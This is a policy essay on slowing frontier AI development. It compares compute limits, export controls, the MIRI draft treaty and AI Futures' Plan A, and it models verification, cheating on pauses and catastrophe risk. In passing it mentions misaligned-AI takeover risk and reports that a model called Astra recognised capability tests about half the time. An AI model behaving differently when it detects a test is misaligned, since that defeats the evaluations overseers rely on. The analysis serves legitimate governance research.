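| Raises safety research to 25% of compute | 57% | 41% | 16% |
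| Spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The ceiling and the lag have this effect because they slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, having done much less safety research, and both countries spend longer with very dangerous systems. Minimum shares of compute instead spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

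This is a serious problem for the current proposals, including the risk ceiling that Lifland and colleagues consider the ideal rule and Amodei's waiting period, which is a shorter version of a lag. A waiting period is attractive for alignment research because it adds time near the end, but that extra time also lets the follower catch up. A ceiling might work better if its assessors also counted the danger from a foreign rival, but Gan's ceiling counts only the leader's own risk.

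The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that an unrestrained takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. They also assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, perhaps because its AI protects everyone. If the follower's takeoff also runs to completion, the global chance of catastrophe is 99 percent with a full-speed race and still 94 percent after the 12-month pause with safety research. Whether one country can make itself safer by slowing down therefore depends on what its AI does about other countries' AIs.

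### Widening the lead

The United States can also slow its competitors. According to The National, Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and with limits on China's remote access to data centres. He also wants action against distillation and stronger protection for algorithmic secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

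In Gan's model, the follower catches up with the leader in 12 months. Halving diffusion from the leader to the follower adds about three months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. These changes aren't equally difficult, and Gan did not estimate their costs, but the results suggest that better security could gain at least as much time as tighter chip controls.

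Slowing American companies would itself reduce diffusion. As Lifland and colleagues note, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

The US has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November 2026, the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. How long the US can slow down without falling behind China therefore depends partly on decisions that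 one administration can make and reverse within a year.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support extending the lead to buy time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. They write for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that is otherwise unsure whether slowing AI is worthwhile. Export controls and better security appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI should advance, because these measures are useful both for winning a race and for slowing down safely.

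### Laws compared with short timelines

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reports, it would double ten times over a period that long. California was faster, though its governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 before signing a narrower one, SB 53, a year later.

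Governments can act much faster under pressure. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported on Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Within four weeks, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres and placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed. But Commerce agents had already spent months investigating the company before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, so drafting the rules was not the main cause of the delay.

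A government that already has the legal power to restrict AI could slow companies within weeks of deciding to. Passing a law to create that power takes longer. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on transparency laws, export controls and data collection because nothing stronger had seemed possible. He thought those measures were not enough, but that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable.

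The elections of 3 November made legislation more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Those requirements would give the government information but not slow anyone down directly.

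President Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats agreed, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), who supports light regulation, expects the veto threat to favour it in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

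Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a compulsory slowdown before then would need either his consent or many Republicans to break with him. Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take weeks. On the shortest timelines, a slowdown under the next president would come too late.

He might consent. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a pause, reports that in the summer of 2026 he moved from a hands-off policy to limiting the release of AI models because of their hacking abilities. States may also act before Congress does, since Democrats took full control of six more of them in November. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that mandatory risk reports and tests would restrain a company determined to get around them.

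Chip controls have the best chance of passing soon. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, so Congress may widen the American lead well before it agrees on how to use it.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown begin with the benefits it would delay. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They think companies may be close to automating AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. If the danger turns out to be small, a slowdown will have delayed those benefits unnecessarily. They therefore prefer measures that would be useful even if the danger is small, such as giving the government better information about what companies are automating. They would slow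 the riskiest research only if it crossed thresholds the government had set in advance.

80,000 Hours replies that a halt to developing more powerful models would leave the existing ones in use, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit them. That makes the loss from a halt smaller, but a patient whose cure depends on a better model would still wait longer.

Some critics distrust regulators more than they distrust the technology. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Freedom Bunker reports that he also thinks rules that only companies with many lawyers can satisfy would let the largest ones keep out competitors. Requirements limited to frontier companies would spare most small firms, but a company trying to reach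 the frontier would still face them. His objection to official power is harder to answer, especially for a risk ceiling, which depends far more on judgement than counting chips does.

The financial objection is that AI companies have borrowed against future revenue. Ball argues that companies are building data centres on the assumption that American AI will have an almost worldwide market, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. He was criticising limits on who may use new models, so his argument is weaker against rules that reserve most compute for serving customers. Those rules would slow research on the next model but still let companies sell the current one.

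Amodei uses the geopolitical objection against a pause but not against a slowdown. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he believes that AI can be built safely. Lifland disagrees about how much time safety requires. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could without losing.

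## How much time an international agreement can buy

If China also slowed its AI development, the United States could go slowly for longer than its current lead allows. Estimates of the time this would gain range from under two years to several decades, and much of the difference comes from how long people expect each country to keep to an agreement. Two groups have each described an agreement in detail. One agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable, and the other would let it improve slowly under joint supervision.

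### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at MIRI and want nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the treaty's limits.

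The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers could add at most 10^23 FLOP of further training to an existing model. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to hand over their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

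To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The group estimates that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP.

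Limits on compute don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The coalition would keep AI chips from states that didn't join. It could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence or, as a last resort, disrupt the project. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars from the limits.

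The agreement has no end date. The coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and experts agreed on a method that works for superintelligence, which could take decades. The group thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It warns that a deal between the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for only a couple of years, until the next country caught up.

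Scher and colleagues believed the draft would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they admitted that governments lacked the political will. They also argued against waiting, because once somebody has trained an AI that can do much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough and governments have to control how people run existing models. This warning is more urgent at the end of 2026, when Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, than it was a year earlier.

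### Plan A

The other proposal is *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 and presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiate the details. In the early 2030s companies resume training in audited data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restarts in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how millions or even billions of these AIs would use the pause to work on alignment in sealed data centres, monitored by other AIs and humans. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote a small part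 of the scenario.

AI Futures takes seriously a complete halt like the one MIRI proposes, which it calls "Plan S". According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group prefers its own plan mainly because it thinks treaties do not last. It argues that even a well-implemented halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another dangerous race. The group would therefore use the time an agreement lasts to build AIs that can help with alignment. It says people should prefer the halt if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AIs would add danger or contribute little to safety.

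Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, but not the weights of their best models. Each government could then see what the other's companies were doing, but so could the staff of a secret project. A commenter on the announcement argued for the opposite, a ban on researchers sharing AI discoveries with each other. One of the scenario's authors replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

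Plan A also addresses the compute overhang in an unusual way. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips rather than lose them. Larsen concedes that building more data centres makes sense only if inspection and mutual destruction are reliable and faster scaling brings large benefits. If the destruction failed, the two countries would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they signed.

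A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains how the two governments would watch each other but not how they would make decisions. This gap is serious because they would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling. MIRI's draft does include a decision procedure, which requires both countries to consent to a change. If they disagree, the existing limits stay in force. That helps maintain a halt, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten.

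### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

A limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes weaker every year because researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The rate may now be higher, because the estimate was made before AI systems began to do much of AI research. It could be lower under an agreement that restricted research.

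The table shows the effect several rates would have over five years. The last row doubles the pace of the 2024 estimate, so two years of gains take one year.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After five years, a 10^24 FLOP run matches an original run of | Limit that would be as strict as 10^24 was at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
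| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 9 | 5.9 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a legal model trained in year five would be as capable as one trained with the original methods on 81 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. To keep the rule as strict as it was, the coalition would have to cut the limit 243-fold by then. The limit would fall below 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years, into the range where the draft lets anyone train without permission. The rule on small clusters would also weaken, because a model that took 16 H100s about two years to train at the start would take them about three days by year five.

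Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that could make a limit obsolete before the coalition could react. Even gradual progress would force the coalition to lower the limit repeatedly. The head of the technical body could lower it for thirty days in an emergency, but after that either country could veto the change.

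Strict limits on chips might also slow algorithmic progress. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter wrote that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, researchers confined to small runs would find or benefit from far fewer improvements. Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario for months, guessed that heavily restricting the chip supply would in many cases buy 15 to 30 years even if algorithmic research continued. Neither gave a calculation, and the difference between the rows of the table shows how much depends on whether chip limits slow algorithmic progress.

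### Secret projects

A government might also sign the agreement and hide some chips. According to Alexander, AI Futures estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the others. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. The group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

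That decade depends on slow algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, then after about 3.8 years the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could train anything the entire stock could have trained at the start. For the hidden chips to stay below that level for ten years, the compute needed could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.5 each year. This comparison is rough because a secret project also needs compute for experiments and for running its models. But it suggests that Plan A's measures to slow algorithmic research matter as much as its search for chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain.

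A country would find it much harder to train a frontier model without data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also from Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model and still used specialised AI chips. AI Futures estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could gather that many in secret. But Alexander expects this protection to disappear eventually, and thinks that no deal between distrustful countries could work once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI.

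### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of the catch-up times for a single country, also asks whether two rivals would keep a mutual pause. In the main example they agree to stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. Gan assigns each country a value for every outcome:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
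| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Each country gains by advancing, whatever its rival does. Advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Without monitoring they therefore race, although both would be better off with a mutual pause.

Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the rival restarts its own research and the cheating country gets only the value of a race. If the probability of discovery in time is p, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which is no more than 2.5 when p is at least 0.32. A one-in-three chance is therefore enough to deter a country with these values. But it doesn't make the other country safe, because a government that cheated anyway would avoid discovery in time about two times in three.

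"In time" means before the cheating country reaches the level where its rival stopped. Gan assumes that the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. For a 32 percent chance of discovering a violation within those 12 months, inspectors must be able to uncover an ongoing violation in 31 months on average.

The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the time to respond shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. A secret project that begins later has more compute and covers the gap faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors then have to find violations faster to keep the same 32 percent chance, which costs more.

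Monitoring eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan chose, that amount buys enough monitoring to deter cheating only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9. Until then the agreement can hold, although a race remains possible if each country expects the other to cheat.

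| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The rival needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The rival needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
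| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

Shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous and so makes the agreement more valuable. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring is enough to cover nearly all 36 months, because a country that cheated after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

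Gan says that the values the countries place on survival and on control of AI are not based on evidence. The cost of monitoring, the leader's fixed response time of 12 months and the follower's initial catch-up time are also assumptions. The general mechanism is more credible than the dates, which shift considerably when the inputs change. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the game with the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the takeoff model, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race looks so deadly that a country would keep waiting rather than restart even if it caught its rival cheating, and the rival knows this, so the threat of a restart does not deter it.

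The game also assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. If the leader waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the start, the follower would get ahead for a time, but the leader would still finish takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Plan A's pause lasts five years. Extending Gan's equations that far, with the frontier still frozen at the start of takeoff, gives a catch-up time of only a little over one month near the end of the pause. For the pause to hold, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's price, and the other country would have to respond immediately. In this model, a five-year pause looks very unlikely to last if compute grows freely and each country could secretly use all its research chips.

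Plan A tries to make both of those conditions false. A cheating country would have only its hidden chips, and if chip production were under joint control, that stock would hardly grow. In Gan's model the response time shrinks only because compute grows, so a fixed stock would stop the decline. In practice, better algorithms would still shorten the time. Plan A also makes cheating more tempting, because the two countries would pause at the same level and a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. At Gan's baseline cost, an agreement between equals can start only if a country needs a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage. If it needs a twelve-month lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4. Whether a five-year pause could last therefore depends above all on how well the two countries control chips.

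### What inspectors can check

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Existing hardware is enough for some of them. Verifying rules on what happens inside data centres would require special devices, which, according to the report, countries could have within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander estimates that the technology in Plan A would take one to two years.

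Governments can already find large data centres, count the chips in them, follow new chips from the factory and send inspectors. But Scher and colleagues say that, with current technology, inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing unless they know where it is. They also expect robust checks to require continuous physical access until engineers have built tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips. Plan A's early freeze needs a simpler check than its later rules, because inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

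Other parts of the proposals are harder to verify. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, which is why the MIRI draft limits compute instead of capability. Plan A's ceiling does limit capability, so inspectors would have to test models that might recognise the test, as OpenAI's Astra did about half the time. No device can detect whether a researcher has had a forbidden idea, so a ban on research would rely on interviews, informants and spies, which provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips.

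Most of these methods also have not been seriously tested against an opponent. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that verification research is under way and calls for a team that would have authority over the test plan, try to defeat the systems, and publish the results, including the failures. It would be risky to rely on a device for a treaty before such a team had attacked it.

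Gan also cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough to rule out secret training may also learn which sites to steal from or bomb. Gan's game counts only the money spent on monitoring, so it leaves out this risk and may understate the burden of inspection.

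### What earlier treaties suggest

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Scher and colleagues point to START I, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union each phased out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, but negotiating it took nine years, with interruptions. A negotiation of that length starting now would end in 2035, the year the pause begins in Plan A.

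Nuclear agreements have also varied greatly in how long they lasted. START and its successor, New START, limited arsenals for about three decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. New START stopped working in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by Alexander's count, barely lasted two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. MIRI's proposal cannot tolerate even one such failure, since in MIRI's view a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

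A cap on nuclear warheads is also easier to keep meaningful than a cap on AI compute. A limit of 6,000 deployed warheads means much the same after ten years, but a fixed limit on FLOP allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. And unlike warheads, the chips that train a dangerous model have civilian uses, such as serving ordinary customers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the more hopeful precedent because nearly every country took part. The United States put it into effect by amending its Clean Air Act, and it would similarly need legislation to bind AI companies. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes for those chemicals, and a country that cheated gained a little money but no power over its rivals. One advantage of an AI agreement is that fewer governments would have to agree at the start, because two countries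 matter far more than the rest.

### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

Official talks had only just begun. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council wrote "AI".

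The announcement followed weeks of public calls for stricter rules and a slower pace, and it shows how far China was willing to go in response. Beijing agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but the announced terms committed neither country to slow down. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University that has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, has a similar, unofficial position. It wants the two powers to work together on "the development and governance" of AI, which is compatible with a limit, but it does not call for one.

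AI Futures thinks China could be persuaded to agree. It expects Chinese leaders to share American worries about losing control, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would be better for it than losing the race. The deal is less attractive to the United States, which would be giving up its lead. AI Futures also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Its scenario avoids the problem of American reluctance by assuming that the United States makes only good decisions.

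Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was warmer about cooperation but promised little more. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the US and China should have "no illusions" about their differences. He expected the dialogue to advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

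Kokotajlo and the Institute for Progress (IFP) differ on how to get from these talks to an agreement. Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow Chinese companies too, even before China accepts. One of IFP's recommendations is more cautious. The US government would use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability. Neither country would have to slow down yet, but both would need to start preparing soon, because the inspection devices could take years to build. The plans Bessent described in November covered testing and incident reports but did not include chip counts or data centre inspections.

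## How much an extra year lowers the risk

Plan A's ten-year delay would make superintelligence safer only if researchers learned something in the meantime, so its benefit depends largely on how quickly they would learn. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. But waiting also has risks, since people keep using existing models.

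### Two sources of danger

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It adds up over time. At 0.01 a month, the total after a year is 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe during that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. In general,

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the total hazard. The AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for an unrestrained takeoff corresponds to H = 1.386.

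Gan uses Bostrom's terms to separate two sources of hazard. "State hazard" is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, where each further month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

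A developer that slows down therefore spends more months with each generation of models but still goes through every generation. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely. Gan calculates that, in that case, requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring them to do research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points. The second rule raises the risk more because it adds time mainly near the end of takeoff.

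In Gan's scenario, total hazard per month rises from 0.0047 at the start of an 18-month takeoff to 1.20 at the end. If it stayed at 1.20, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

### When a pause lowers the risk

Suppose a developer stops building stronger models for d months but keeps its current model in use and continues its safety research. Whether this lowers the risk depends on three quantities:

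- w is the hazard per month from the current model when the pause begins.
- m is the rate at which safety research lowers hazard. If m is 0.086, a month of research removes about 8 percent of whatever hazard remains.
- A is the total hazard that would still lie ahead if nobody paused.

Gan first assumes that compute does not grow during the pause and that the developer afterwards follows the same path it would have followed without the pause. Gan then derives the effect of the pause in three steps.

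1. During the pause there is no step hazard. State hazard starts at w and falls as researchers learn, reaching we^(−mu) after u months. Over the whole pause it adds up to w(1 − e^(−md))/m.
2. After the pause, the new knowledge multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−md). That removes A(1 − e^(−md)).
3. The difference between the two is the change in total hazard:

change = (1 − e^(−md)) × (w/m − A).

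The pause helps only if A is greater than w/m, the hazard people would face if they kept the current model and waited forever. In that case a longer pause always helps more, although the risk can never fall below the level that w/m implies. If A is smaller, any pause does harm. If research achieves nothing (m = 0), the pause only adds wd to the hazard.

The last result changes if chips accumulate. In that case, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless, because the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level. But this assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, the accumulated chips could raise the risk instead.

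### What one year achieves in a worked example

The table below is a new calculation from Gan's rule, with compute held fixed. It starts from a 75 percent risk, so A is 1.386. It sets w at 0.01, about four times Gan's starting value, which makes waiting look more dangerous than Gan's value would. The row with m = 0.086 uses Gan's figure for safety research.

| Productivity of safety research | No pause | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
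|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0) | 75% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| Half of Gan's figure (m = 0.043) | 75% | 60% | 47% | 27% |
| Gan's figure (m = 0.086) | 75% | 43% | 24% | 12% |
| Twice Gan's figure (m = 0.172) | 75% | 20% | 8% | 6% |

With Gan's figure for research, the first year lowers the risk by 32 percentage points and the second by 19. The next three years together lower it by only about 13, because the risk is approaching its floor of 11 percent.

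Developers can partly choose which row applies to them. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because companies also learn by studying the models they have deployed. A company that uses all its chips to serve customers during the pause therefore learns at half the normal speed. If it moves the chips from capability research to safety research, it learns at a little over twice the normal speed, so a year of pause lowers the risk more than two years of ordinary safety work would. On these assumptions, the simple halt that Lifland and colleagues proposed, with all compute going to customers, wastes much of the extra time.

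The table cannot show that a year of research is this valuable, because m is an assumption. The AI Futures Project judged that its proposed cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represented the cap as a 12-month pause with ordinary safety spending, then solved for the value of m that would produce 40 percent. The calculation therefore assumes that a year helps a great deal. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

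That gap in the evidence limits what a government can promise. Gan considers a rule that keeps monthly hazard below about 0.05 and delays no level of capability by more than a year. By the end of takeoff, safety knowledge would have to cut the hazard from the most capable model by a factor of about 57. At the productivity Gan assumes, that would take 17 months even if all compute went to safety. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no rule can meet both limits.

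The starting risk is also a judgement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and 25 percent as the lower end. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent for similarly bad outcomes. If the danger from the current model falls in proportion to the starting risk, a one-year pause in the worked example lowers a 25 percent risk to about 11 percent and a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent.

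However, whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how large the later risk is relative to the current hazard. Someone who puts the later risk at 10 percent but still thinks the current model carries a hazard of 0.01 a month should oppose the pause, because waiting would add slightly more danger than research would remove.

### Whether an early or a late year is worth more

A late pause delays the end of takeoff by more than an early one, but it also means keeping a more dangerous model for a year. Gan finds that, with fixed compute and constant research productivity, this added exposure makes late pauses much less valuable. At ordinary safety spending, an extra month at the start of takeoff lowers total hazard by 0.117, but from about month 16 an extra month raises it.

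The timing of a year-long pause makes a large difference. With Gan's own value for w, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. By the same rule, one about halfway up the capability range, around month 15, lowers it only to about 67 percent. By then the model in use has a hazard of about 0.05 a month, and a quarter of the total hazard has already passed, so new knowledge can no longer reduce that part.

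The case for waiting therefore depends on better models making safety research more productive. Research in the later year would have to be about four times as productive as in the early year to lower the risk by the same amount. That may be possible, since Larsen and colleagues guessed that powerful AI assistants could make research five to ten times as productive. But in Gan's scenario, researchers would have some of that help from the first day.

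Another reason to wait is that early knowledge may stop applying as models change. Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the chips from capability research go to safety research. When research became three times as productive over takeoff, pausing at once was still best. When half the early knowledge lost its value by the end, the best start moved to about month two, but was barely better than pausing at once. With both changes, the best start was month nine, and the risk fell to 27 percent instead of 30. These results suggest that a government loses little by starting its pause fairly far ahead of the ideal month.

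### Whether the first years matter most

In the worked example, each additional year lowers the risk by less than the year before. People on forums disagree about whether the real risk would fall in the same way.

One side expects the returns to extra time to diminish very steeply, with the value of a slowdown rising with the logarithm of takeoff's length, or even more slowly. Stretching takeoff from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and it would be much easier. This side expects steep diminishing returns because research usually makes its fastest gains at the beginning, extra time doesn't help with a problem that is already solved, and even a short slowdown keeps people from being taken by surprise. If the value is logarithmic, adding a year to a six-month takeoff is worth more than eleven times as much as adding a year to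 a ten-year takeoff.

The other side replies that a good future may require people to solve several problems, and that short pauses may do little if failing at any one of them would ruin the outcome. Besides keeping control of AI, people might have to learn whether AI systems can suffer, prevent a small group from taking power, and protect human judgement from AI persuasion. Some of these are philosophical problems that may take decades to solve.

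A formula from that exchange makes the point with numbers. Suppose the chance of solving one problem after x years of delay is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of failing to solve one problem starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems and solving one doesn't make solving the others more likely, the chance of solving all four is the chance of solving one, raised to the fourth power.

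| Years of delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |
| 40 | 97% | 88% |

For a single problem, the first decade adds 25 points and the second adds 12.5. For four problems, the first decade adds 25 and the second adds 27. Returns diminish after that. The contrast is clearer within the first decade, where the yearly gain falls from 3.3 points in the first year to 1.8 in the tenth with one problem, but rises from 1.8 to 2.9 with four.

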